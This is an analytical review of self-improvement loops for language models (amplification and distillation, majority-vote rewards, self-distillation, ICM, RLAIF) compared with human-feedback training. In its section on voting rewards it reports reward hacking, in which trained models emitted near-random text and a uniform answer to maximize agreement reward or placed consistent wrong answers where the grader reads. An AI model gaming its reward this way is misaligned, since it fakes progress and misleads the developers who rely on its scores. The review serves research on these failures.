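In Christiano and colleagues' permutation task, ξ was zero because the rule for combining answers was exact.

The addition experiment in *Compositional Self-Improvement* started with numbers of three to seven digits and added two digits per round. On this schedule, a model that labelled longer sums directly made little or no progress, while one trained on labels assembled from blocks of digits, with a filter for carries between blocks, reached 23 digits. Lee and colleagues' direct method had reached much longer sums in ordinary addition, but they started with two million labelled examples, eight times as many as in this experiment, and added one digit per round. Direct self-labelling seems to need a well-trained initial model and small increases in length.

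Combining answers still required an accurate starting model. In grid navigation, a model that solved 99.4% of single rooms went on to solve 80.9% of routes through two to thirteen rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

Even a filter that removes every wrong label can leave the training data without some kinds of examples. In one task, the model had to find the length of the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The loop made longer strings by joining two short ones and took the longer of their runs as the answer. For 01111 and 11200, this gives four, but the joined string contains six 1s in a row. A filter can discard such cases, but then no training string has a run longer than those in its parts. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the true run was three symbols longer than either part's.

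These labels can also help ordinary reinforcement learning get started. On chains of five string operations, a model rewarded only for correct final answers never produced one, so it had no reward to learn from. After brief training on combined labels, only 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily with the same reinforcement learning.

Other loops use an outside verifier to choose what the model trains on. In *Teaching by Failure* (2025), the verifier finds problems the model gets wrong, and training on those brings substantial gains on longer inputs. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* that moving from easy to hard problems can help when a verifier filters the answers, though the guaranteed gains eventually level off.

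### Ord's case for language models

Ord argues that language models might be able to improve the way AlphaGo Zero did. A developer would repeatedly amplify a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o with long chains of reasoning and distill only the final answers. Each round could take much less time than pretraining a new model. Ord considers this a plausible route to rapid gains in general ability and calls AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept.

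He also gives several reasons the loop might fail, including that it could plateau quickly or that each round might need a larger network to learn the results of the previous one. The Go results illustrate both concerns, since the 40-block network stopped improving while search could still add more than 2,000 points.

The process might also need too many rounds, or each round might take too long. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run completed 196 rounds, an average of one every 22 minutes. A language model has to write and select a large set of long answers before each round of training, so 196 rounds would be a much bigger undertaking. Ord adds that developers might need years of engineering to overcome obstacles along the way.

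His last reservation is that the loop might work only in mathematics and programming. For essays, he suggests that a model could write many drafts, edit them over several rounds and keep those it rates most original and least flawed. The loop would then depend on the model's own ratings instead of a definite result, such as who won a game of Go. None of the experiments on games, sums or mazes tested a loop that depended on such ratings.

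## Experiments on language models trained on their own answers

A language model that trains on its own answers has no outside signal of success, such as the result of a game of Go, unless the developer supplies one. Some developers supply nothing, while others check the model's final answers against an answer key or show it full worked solutions during training. Loops that use nothing from outside are the best test of Deep Cogito's claim about overseers, because a worked solution is itself a kind of oversight.

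The early experiments ran for only a few rounds. STaR (2022) trained a model on the reasoning that had led it to correct answers. When the model failed, STaR gave it the correct answer and prompted it to justify that answer. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) trained on majority-voted answers instead of using an answer key, and ReST-EM (2023) again filtered answers by correctness. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), researchers at Meta tested the distillation step directly by training a model to immediately give the answers it had reached with several kinds of extra computation. This worked when the extra computation was rephrasing the question or removing misleading context, but it failed for chain-of-thought reasoning in school mathematics. Deep Cogito describes the same difficulty in its footnote about distilling without the chains of thought.

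Researchers have since largely moved from filtering and fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and on-policy self-distillation. One reason, according to Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, is that self-distillation provides a separate target for each token of any solution, right or wrong. STaR gives every token of a successful solution the same credit, and the model learns nothing from failed solutions.

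### Voting as a reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to train a mathematics model with seven billion parameters repeatedly on its own answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it ended in the most common answer to its problem and 0 otherwise, and the researchers then updated the model once by reinforcement learning. They tested the model on contests outside the training data.

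At its best, the method roughly doubled the base model's accuracy, whichever of three problem sets it trained on. On two of the sets, it matched training with the true answers, within statistical error. On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, then fell sharply. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen at most 9,600 problems by the peak, so the decline began before it had finished its first pass through the data.

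The reward shot up as accuracy collapsed. The model had started writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree. Training on the easier MATH problems collapsed in a similar way after more than two passes. Stopping early preserves the peak accuracy, but Shafayat and colleagues choose the stopping point with a small set of problems whose answers they know, so a developer who follows their advice still needs some known answers.

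*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder collapse. The reasoning of its vote-trained models stayed largely intact, but they put a consistent wrong answer in the box that the grader reads. Their scores on code and general knowledge stayed about the same. The paper's remedy is to require agreement across reworded versions of a question. Another method, TTRL-Guard, intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, finds that such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers and cannot guarantee that the most common answer is correct.

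### Learning from revisions

Wu and colleagues, whose revision method appeared earlier, used it in place of a vote and drew on no outside information about the answers. The model gets no hint about whether the solution it is revising is right. Let q be the question, a₁ the current model's first attempt and a₂ its revision of that attempt. The teacher, π₀, is a frozen copy of the original model, and π is the model in training. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

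L₁ = D(π₀(· | q, a₁) ‖ π(· | q))

L₂ = D(π₀(· | q, a₂) ‖ π(· | q, a₁))

L₃ = D_ω(π₀(· | q, a₂) ‖ π(· | q))

D is the forward KL divergence at each token of the student's response, with large values capped. L₁ improves the direct answer, L₂ improves revision, and L₃ transfers the benefit of the second attempt directly to the first. The weights in L₃, ω, range from 0.5 to 1.5 and are largest at tokens where swapping a₁ for a₂ changes the teacher's prediction most. For the 4B model on one contest, L₁ alone raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, L₁ and L₂ together raised it to 71.4%, and all three raised it to 72.5%.

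The tests used Alibaba's Qwen3 models on five mathematics contests: AIME 2025 and 2026, HMMT February 2025 and 2026, and BRUMO 2025. The table gives average accuracy over the five contests. TTRL uses the vote as a reward, and TTPO mainly distils solutions that agree with the vote.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 34.8% | 55.8% | 60.1% |
| TTRL, one answer | 36.2% | 58.0% | 61.2% |
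| TTPO, one answer | 40.0% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| Trained on revisions, one answer | 42.0% | 61.9% | 64.2% |
| Untrained, after ten revisions | 39.7% | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| TTPO with voting, equal token budget | 44.7% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Trained on revisions, after ten revisions | 50.5% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

For the 8B model, ten revisions add 6.2 points before training. Training raises the first answer's score by 4.1 points, about two thirds as much. The trained 1.7B model does better on its first answer than the untrained one did after ten revisions. After training, ten revisions still add about eight points at every model size, so this loop had plenty left to distil when training stopped, unlike Song and colleagues' self-checking loop.

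Three other label-free methods also scored below training on revisions. One of them, CANON, shows the teacher the most confident solution among those that agree with the vote. All three models performed worse after training with CANON than before.

These numbers are unusual because the model trains on the test questions themselves. Wu and colleagues trained a separate copy for each contest, using its questions without the answers. Each copy made 100 updates on 32 questions at a time, so in a 30-question contest it trained on each question more than 100 times. This is a legitimate way to answer a fixed set of hard questions, but the scores overstate how much the model would improve on other questions.

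In the transfer tests, training the 4B model on AIME 2026 raised its average on three other contests by 2.4 points, compared with 6.2 when it trained on each of those contests directly. Training on HMMT 2026 raised the average on three other contests by 3.1 points, again compared with 6.2 from direct training. So about two fifths to half of the gain carried over. TTRL's gain did not carry over, and its scores on the other contests fell slightly below the untrained model's.

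The one-answer scores are more reliable than the scores after ten revisions. The one-answer scores average twelve answers per question, and training on revisions raised them in all 15 combinations of contest and model size, by 2.8 to 9.4 points. The settings list a single random seed, which suggests one training run per combination, but 15 gains out of 15 are very unlikely to be luck. Wu and colleagues state that the scores after ten revisions also average twelve attempts, yet all 15 of the trained models' scores equal whole numbers of questions, such as 26 out of 30. A single attempt per question would produce that pattern, while an average of twelve almost never would. On these scores, the 8B model leads TTPO with voting by 110 to 103 out of 153 questions, and the 4B and 1.7B models lead by six and nine questions. These leads are small, since one question is worth over three points on a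 30-question contest.

Wu and colleagues also looked at whether training can overturn a wrong majority. On AIME 2026, the most common of the untrained 4B model's 64 answers was wrong on six of the 30 questions. After training, it was right on two of those six, but it must have become wrong on two others, because the total number right stayed at 24. Average accuracy for single answers rose from 66.6% to 71.4%, even though the vote solved no more questions than before.

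Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of iterating, which Deep Cogito's releases never did, by training a version whose attempts a₁ and a₂ always came from the original model instead of the improving one. Its first answers scored 1.7 points lower on AIME 2026 and 3.8 points lower on HMMT 2026. After ten revisions, the gaps were 8.9 and 3.8 points. Training on the improved model's own work therefore helps, at least over 100 updates. For the 4B model on AIME 2026, those updates would take about 14 hours on four GPUs at the reported speed.

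### What an answer key adds

An answer key removes the hardest part of the loop, recognising a good answer. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's ability depends on that step. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed 67.0% of the software faults in a standard test at the first attempt. At least one of eight attempts was right for 79.0% of the faults, and when a model chose among the attempts, its choice was right for 76.4%. In a test with another model, giving the selector more information about the code raised the share of the possible gain it recovered from 24% to 40%, with the same candidates. The study involved no training, but the gain from selection is the improvement that a round of distillation would try to train into the model.

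The answer key doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, scores each answer against others to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Self-distillation can have the same problem. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) notes that when the teacher learns from a correct attempt by the same model, it has no example for a question if every attempt at it fails.

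Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, used a model's failed attempts to train it. When a program fails its tests, the model writes an explanation of what went wrong and adds any reusable lesson to a running list. The teacher uses both to set the training targets. On a programming puzzle that the model could almost never solve, ordinary self-distillation reached 0.6% accuracy and the new method 35.8%, with only one attempt at each training problem. The feedback still came from outside the model, by running the programs, and it included more than whether each answer was right or wrong.

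In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) asked whether such a loop can improve a model further than RLVR can. They trained Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems until further RLVR brought no gain. They then had the model answer, criticise its own answer and try again over several turns, and rewarded it only if the last answer matched the key. This training raised its first-attempt accuracy from 23.7% to 29.8%, and its accuracy after 20 rounds of revision from 30.4% to 39.4%. Using the same extra compute for ordinary RLVR brought no improvement.

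This is good evidence that amplification during training can improve a model whose performance has plateaued under RLVR. However, the training step was reinforcement learning, with no explicit distillation, and the model's first answers improved as a side effect.

Wu and Raghunathan also trained a separate critic using full worked solutions. A model finds errors it would otherwise miss when it can compare an attempt with a solution, and the critic learns to reproduce those criticisms without seeing the solution. With this critic, first attempts scored 31.2% and final attempts 43.3%. The worked solutions therefore added 1.4 points to the first-attempt score, beyond the 6.1 points from the answer key alone.

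### Worked solutions and a teacher that improves

Zhao and colleagues used the usual form of on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is given a worked solution as extra context. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the original model. The teacher and student differed most on stylistic words rather than mathematical ones, so the researchers capped each word's contribution to the loss.

The method takes little compute. With the 1.7B Qwen3 model, it outperformed GRPO at the same number of steps while generating at most 1,024 tokens per answer, compared with 16,000 for GRPO. Within 100 steps, over half of GRPO's batches had no variation in reward and so provided no training signal.

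Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, unfroze the teacher. Write x for the problem, g for its verified solution and y for the student's response. With the weights after k updates, the student's and teacher's distributions for token t are

p(t) = π_k(· | x, y before t) and q(t) = π_k(· | x, g, y before t)

and the loss is the average of KL(q(t) ‖ p(t)) over the response. After each update, the new weights serve as both student and teacher. A second loss counters the tendency to ramble. The model rewrites its own response more briefly without seeing g, and trains on the rewrite if it is shorter, reaches the correct answer and passes a few checks of form. In the 8B run, 72% of rewrites qualified.

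Yin and colleagues drew on 14,717 mathematics problems with verified solutions. The 8B model trained on 16 problems per update and reached its best average score across four contests, 65.97%, after using only about 1,600 of them. Zhao and colleagues' frozen teacher scored 30.35% on the same tests.

That gap is much less impressive given Qwen3's two modes. The models reason at length before answering in thinking mode and answer more briefly in non-thinking mode. Yin and colleagues trained and tested in non-thinking mode, but they also report the untrained models' scores in thinking mode.

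| Qwen3 model | Untrained, non-thinking | Frozen teacher | Improving teacher with rewrites | Untrained, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 9.17% | 10.35% | 26.88% | 36.88% |
| 4B | 17.57% | 22.85% | 61.88% | 60.00% |
| 8B | 19.51% | 30.35% | 65.97% | 62.08% |

Switching on thinking mode gives the untrained 8B model 92% of the improvement that training does. The trained model's answers also grew from about 3,900 tokens to 17,600, close to the 18,100 that thinking mode uses. The loop mostly taught the model to reason at length with thinking mode off, which it could already do with thinking mode on, and did very little to help it reach the same answers without long reasoning.

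The trained model's remaining lead over thinking mode is 3.9 points at 8B and 1.9 points at 4B, and at 1.7B it trails by ten points. Even the 8B lead depends on the test settings. Wu and colleagues tested the same untrained 8B model in thinking mode with a higher token limit. On the three contests that both teams used, it averaged 61.6% in their tests and 57.8% in Yin and colleagues' tests, while the trained model averaged 63.3%. The trained model's lead on those contests is therefore between 1.8 and 5.6 points, though it might also have scored higher with the higher limit.

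The result for Google's Gemma-4-12B-IT is more persuasive. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.6% while the average answer stayed at about 8,500 tokens, so longer reasoning cannot explain the gain. The frozen teacher lowered this model's accuracy to 51.0%.

Yin and colleagues also tested their recipe with a frozen teacher. Without the rewriting loss, the 8B model reached 48.0% with the frozen teacher and 65.8% with an improving one. About half of the gap to Zhao and colleagues' method therefore comes from other changes, such as presenting the solution as the model's own earlier text. At 4B, the frozen version reached only 25.3%, so the improving teacher accounts for nearly all of the gap.

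The likely reason is that a teacher that has read the solution is a poor guide to recovering from mistakes. At the end of a wrong response, the original 8B teacher gave stopping an average probability of about 90%. At points where a response had begun to reconsider, it gave the next word, often "Wait", only 33%. After 200 updates, the student had become more likely to reconsider its answers, and so had the teacher, which now gave 41% to stopping and 77% to the next word.

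### Lost variety and lost doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that self-distillation could shorten a model's reasoning while reducing its performance in mathematics by up to 40%. The teacher expressed less uncertainty when its extra context revealed more, and the student copied that confidence. This improved performance on problems like those in training, especially when they covered a narrow range, but reduced it on unfamiliar problems, where a model needs to notice that its approach may be wrong. Deep Cogito reported shorter reasoning chains at equal accuracy on familiar tests for v2, but a developer who sees this result would have to test unfamiliar problems to rule out a loss of performance there.

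A model's answers can become less varied even when its average accuracy improves. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied distillation from a teacher that is given one of the model's own correct answers. On path-finding and science questions, the trained models on average matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning, but their pass@k curves flattened, meaning that extra attempts stopped helping. They also failed in new settings that called for several different strategies. The teacher favours responses that resemble its example, which reflects what the model already tends to write.

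Losing variety matters more for IDA than for a single round of training, because the next round's amplification depends on it. The loss is not inevitable. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that distilling whole responses made a 4B model's answers more alike, particularly in biology. A version that used the model's reflections and distilled only parts of the response kept more variety and raised average accuracy on four sciences and tool use from 67.0% to 72.8%.

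### How long the improvement lasted

These studies update the weights after every small batch, so a "round" is a much smaller step than in AlphaGo Zero or STaR. Each update in Wu and colleagues' study uses 32 questions and moves the student only part of the way towards its targets.

| Loop | Information from outside | Updates | Course of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, 7B, on DAPO | None | Beyond 600 | Peaked at 400–600, then collapsed |
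| Wu and colleagues, 4B | None | 100 | Still ahead of the other methods at the end |
| Yin and colleagues, 14B | Worked solutions | 50 | 66.4% at 30, 65.2% at 50 |
| Yin and colleagues, 8B | Worked solutions | 200 | 66.0% at 100, 64.6% at 200 |
| Yin and colleagues, 4B without rewrites | Worked solutions | 200 | 60.0% at 50, 49.6% at 200 |
| Yin and colleagues, 1.7B | Worked solutions | 200 | 26.9% at 50, 1.5% at 200 |

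The collapsed 1.7B model wrote about 32,000 tokens per answer, nearly the maximum, which suggests that it had learned to keep reconsidering without finishing. Including verified solutions in the teacher's prompt did not prevent this. For their main results, Yin and colleagues report the highest score on the test contests among up to seven checkpoints. The choice of checkpoint makes little difference at 8B, where scores varied by less than two points after the first 100 updates, but at 1.7B the method can look useful or harmful depending on the checkpoint. Each of these curves comes from a single training run.

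None of the loops kept improving their models for long. The longest period of improvement lasted several hundred small updates, and the larger models trained on worked solutions levelled off within 150 updates. Wu and Raghunathan completed one round of their procedure, but they suggest alternating it with further training of the critic.

### Outside mathematics and code

Most of the remaining evidence comes from science questions. Yin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, yet their 8B model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48.6% to 58.3%, and their 4B model's rose from 42.6% to 47.5%. Both trained models wrote longer answers, and there is no thinking-mode score for comparison, so these gains are open to the same doubt as the contest results. Training with the frozen teacher lowered the 4B model's score to 39.0%.

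Wu and Raghunathan's critic did even better in science than in mathematics. On chemistry, biology, physics and materials science questions that Qwen3-8B almost never answered correctly, revision guided by the trained critic raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, compared with 2.1% for an untrained critic. The critic was trained using reference solutions, but the model that wrote the answers did not change, so the result shows better amplification before any distillation.

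Without such help, voting is an unreliable source of training targets for science problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers from small models with a vote among 64 answers, and the vote lowered accuracy on most of the hard problems. Neither the level of agreement in a few samples nor the model's token-level uncertainty identified the problems on which voting would help. Distilling those votes would train the model on targets less accurate than its own single answers, with no easy way to tell which ones to discard.

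Zhang and colleagues also tested models on labelling financial terms in company filings, where learning from explained failures also beat ordinary self-distillation. A program can check the answers to this task, as it can for the contests and the science questions. Wu and colleagues list open-ended tasks as future work, and none of these experiments measured whether a loop can improve essays or advice.

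## Direct comparisons with human feedback

Developers use RLHF for tasks such as essays and advice, where there is no answer key. No published study appears to have compared an IDA loop with RLHF using the same base model, prompts and compute, so nobody has directly tested Deep Cogito's claim that IDA is faster and more scalable than RLHF.

The experiments closest to a direct comparison keep most of the RLHF pipeline and change only whether people, a larger model, or the model in training compares the answers. They test whether a model's judgements can replace human ratings as a training signal, but not whether amplifying and distilling answers works better than reinforcement learning on a reward.

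### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, came closest. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together. An example might be two responses with the claim that A is more helpful and harmless than B, which the model marks true or false. A labelled set D gets the score

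U(D) = α · Σ log P(y | x, the other labelled examples) − I(D)

where the sum runs over every example x with its label y. P is the probability that the model gives to that label after reading the other examples, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. Marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true is a contradiction. Without the second term, the model could score well by giving every example the same label.

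There are too many possible labellings to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most likely given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks during the run. A change that lowers U by 5 is kept 61% of the time at T = 10 but less than 1% of the time at T = 1, so the search can escape a bad start and later rarely accepts changes that lower U that much.

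| Task | True labels | Human labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 60% (people's own accuracy) | 79.7% |

Only the Alpaca row compares ICM with training on human preference ratings. The test has 933 pairs, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so a lead of 2.5 points is modest evidence. Each human training label also came from a single annotator, while each test label was the majority choice of four. Training on several ratings per pair would have been a stronger baseline, though a more expensive one.

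Wen and colleagues also made the best-matched comparison available by training two assistants from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a variant of ICM that resembles IDA. They divided 5,000 pairs of responses into groups, trained a copy of the model on the labels of all groups but one, and had it relabel the remaining group. After doing this for every group and removing contradictions, they trained the model on the new labels and repeated the process, which improved the model's judgements but not its answers.

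One reward model was trained on these labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Each was then used to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. An Anthropic production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants about the same on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, and it learned 2.5 times as fast on chat. Because all these scores are automatic, they don't show whether people liked the two assistants equally.

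The reward models were less evenly matched. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, human labels produced the more accurate reward model on average. It reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the reward models scored close to chance. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly ahead. The stronger model therefore gained more from human labels in this comparison, although Wen and colleagues expect self-labelling to overtake human ratings as models become superhuman at more tasks.

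### Attempts to reproduce and explain the result

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, could not reproduce ICM with the published code, although they confirmed their settings with ICM's authors. On the Alpaca pairs, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the run covered 256 examples. Without known answers, a user could not have told when to stop the run. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the original ICM paper, also worked on this follow-up.

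Much simpler methods achieved most of the benefit. Shrivastava and colleagues found that showing the pretrained model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between prompting it with no examples and prompting it with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so that part of the gap reflects how well the model followed the format of the task. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, and removing it raised scores slightly with no examples and by more with randomly labelled ones.

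Another problem with the TruthfulQA result is that the check for contradictions revealed which answers to a question shared the same true label. Once the model correctly labelled one obviously false answer, the check could determine the labels of the others. Information from the answer key therefore leaked into a method meant to work without one.

Consistency seems to matter more when the examples have to convey a point of view. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a model use ICM to label survey questions as people of a given country or political affiliation would answer them. They put the labelled examples in the prompt of Llama 3.1 70B and tested it on other questions. It predicted the most common answer 71.7% of the time for countries and 81.9% for American political groups, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the labels came from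 the surveys. With labels that were equally accurate but less consistent with one another, it scored about eight points lower on both tests.

### Feedback from models

Researchers began replacing human raters with models before ICM. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) trained its reward model on a mixture of human and model preferences but did not compare the two. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared them in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small PaLM 2 models with the same algorithm and prompts, using either human preferences or those of a larger PaLM 2 model, and asked people to judge the results. The baseline was the same small model before reinforcement learning.

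| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Dialogue, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

People also rated 88% of the responses trained on AI feedback as harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

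These results support AI feedback as a substitute for human ratings, but a larger model supplied the judgements, so the experiment was partly distillation from a teacher. Two further tests used no larger model. In the first, the labeller was the same size as the model being trained, and people preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. In the second, on helpful dialogue, the same checkpoint served as both starting model and judge, scoring each response from 1 to 10 during training. The resulting model beat the baseline 66% of the time, while RLHF beat the same baseline 64% of the time. This is probably the cleanest evidence that a model's own judgement can match human ratings on an open-ended task, although Lee and colleagues did not compare those two models head to head.

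Amplifying the judge helped little. Having it reason before each judgement raised its agreement with people by at most 1.4 points, and averaging over several sampled lines of reasoning, which is close to majority voting, lowered agreement. Independent attempts at a mathematics problem can converge on the correct answer, but repeated judgements of the same two summaries may only repeat the model's biases.

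Self-rewarding models repeat this kind of judging in rounds, each time writing several responses, scoring them and training on the preferred and rejected ones. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) ran three rounds on Llama 2 70B. The resulting model surpassed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges responses to instructions. That comparison was with a finished model, so it has the same weakness as Deep Cogito's comparisons with Llama.

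*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the approach with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over four rounds. A version that also judged its own judgements reached 39.4%. Both runs relied on human ratings, because Meta had trained the starting model on human preferences and the researchers used responses ranked by people to teach it to judge. The experiment therefore shows what self-training can add after human feedback. ICM is a stronger test of training without human ratings, since it starts from a model with no post-training.

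Later work suggests that the early claims for AI feedback were too broad. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, reports that on wider evaluations, including reasoning, the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to models. No study has established the best balance between human and AI feedback across all domains. Lambert also notes that model judges tend to favour their own writing, which is a particular risk when the same model writes and judges. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), self-judging models consistently improved more when given a reference answer from another model.

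### What "scalable" can mean

A method can be scalable because each example takes few resources to produce, because training finishes quickly, because more compute keeps improving results, or because it works where people cannot judge the answers. Evidence that a method is scalable in one of these ways is weak evidence for the others.

Model judgements are cheaper per example than human ones. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, so 5,000 comparisons would cost $5,000 to $50,000 or more. A model judgement costs less than a cent, so 5,000 would cost under $50, and even 32 judgements for each of the 5,000 pairs would cost under $1,600.

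A loop that votes on long solutions is a different matter. With N questions, k samples per question, L tokens per sample and a price of c per token, the samples cost N × k × L × c. Human ratings at price h cost N × h, so sampling is cheaper only if

c < h/(k × L)

Shafayat and colleagues drew 32 solutions per problem, and the untrained Qwen3 8B model used about 18,100 tokens per solution in thinking mode. That is about 580,000 tokens per question, or 2.9 billion for 5,000 questions. If a human rating costs $1 per question, the loop saves money only when a million tokens cost less than about $1.73. If a rating costs $10, the limit is $17.30. With eight samples of 5,000 tokens, the limits rise to $25 and $250. Whether replacing human raters saves money therefore depends partly on how many tokens the model generates. RLHF also has sampling costs, both for the responses that people compare and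 for the reinforcement learning that follows.

ICM can also take a lot of compute. It rescores all the existing labels whenever it considers a new one, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples in a batch. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four H200 graphics processors. A simpler method, which repeatedly fed the model's own labels back into its prompt, labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

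There is less evidence on calendar time. Models can label data faster than a team of people, and they can do so again after every round. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds of human rating as effective but expensive and slow. Wen and colleagues' assistant learned faster on chat, which is the closest result to a controlled measurement, but it covers only the reinforcement learning stage. There is no RLHF run to compare with Deep Cogito's 75 days.

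Gains have tended to fade in later rounds. The self-rewarding Llama 3 model gained 4.5 points in its third round and only 0.6 in its fourth. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the win rate of another Llama 3 model that judged its own answers fell from 21.8% in the second round to 16.9% in the third. That experiment reused the same prompts in every round, and the paper suggests that new prompts might have helped.

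More training data produced mixed results. When Shrivastava and colleagues used more than ten times as many examples, training on true labels improved results by about ten points, while their label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size. Wen and colleagues found that ICM's reward models improved by five or six points when the number of pairs rose from 512 to 5,000. Reward models trained on those 5,000 self-labelled pairs were also better than ones trained on 512 human-labelled pairs, by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Unlabelled pairs can therefore make up for scarce human ratings. Nobody has compared how IDA and RLHF improve as both receive more compute.

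The evidence that ICM helps with tasks beyond human judgement comes mainly from the blog posts, where people were right 60% of the time and ICM about 80%. A developer who trained on those people's labels would have taught the model many errors. However, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the pretrained model scored about 75% with better prompts and no examples, and that their simpler methods also matched prompting with true labels. ICM brought out an ability that the model already had. The researchers could also check the result against recorded answers, which a developer would not have for a task that nobody can judge.

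### What ratings add to what a model already knows

The main objection to replacing human ratings is that they carry information about what people want, which a model's consistency may not contain. To show this, Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model could label the poems consistently by many standards and had no information indicating this one.

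More ordinary goals can also be hard to convey. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that a model asked to make its responses more helpful mostly made them longer, and sometimes drifted off topic. A model trained on human preference data to improve responses did better than one working from such instructions. Revision is a common form of amplification in IDA, so if a model's revisions mostly lengthen its answers, distillation will teach it to write longer answers.

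Defenders of unsupervised training reply that pretrained models already contain much of this information, because they were trained on large amounts of text in which people praise, complain, explain and argue. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes this reply mathematically by treating the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which patterns of behaviour are plausible. It argues that choosing the most coherent pattern guards against overfitting a few labels. On this account, the procedure needs no new labels, but the training pipeline as a whole is still partly supervised.

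A rough calculation makes the reply more plausible. A comparison between two responses carries at most one bit of information. If raters pick the better response three times in four, close to the agreement rates that Lee and colleagues cite for summaries, the limit falls to about 0.19 bits. Five thousand single ratings then carry at most about 950 bits, roughly as much as 120 characters of plain text takes to store. That is far too little to teach a model what helpfulness means, but ample for choosing among meanings the model has already learned. Training without ratings can get this choice wrong.

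In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a relative of ICM that needs less compute, along with several methods that read a model's internal activity. When the task was to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On mathematics problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. The methods were also about as confident on contested political values as on arithmetic. The researchers warn that without true labels, such failures can go unnoticed until they cause harm. They did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model.

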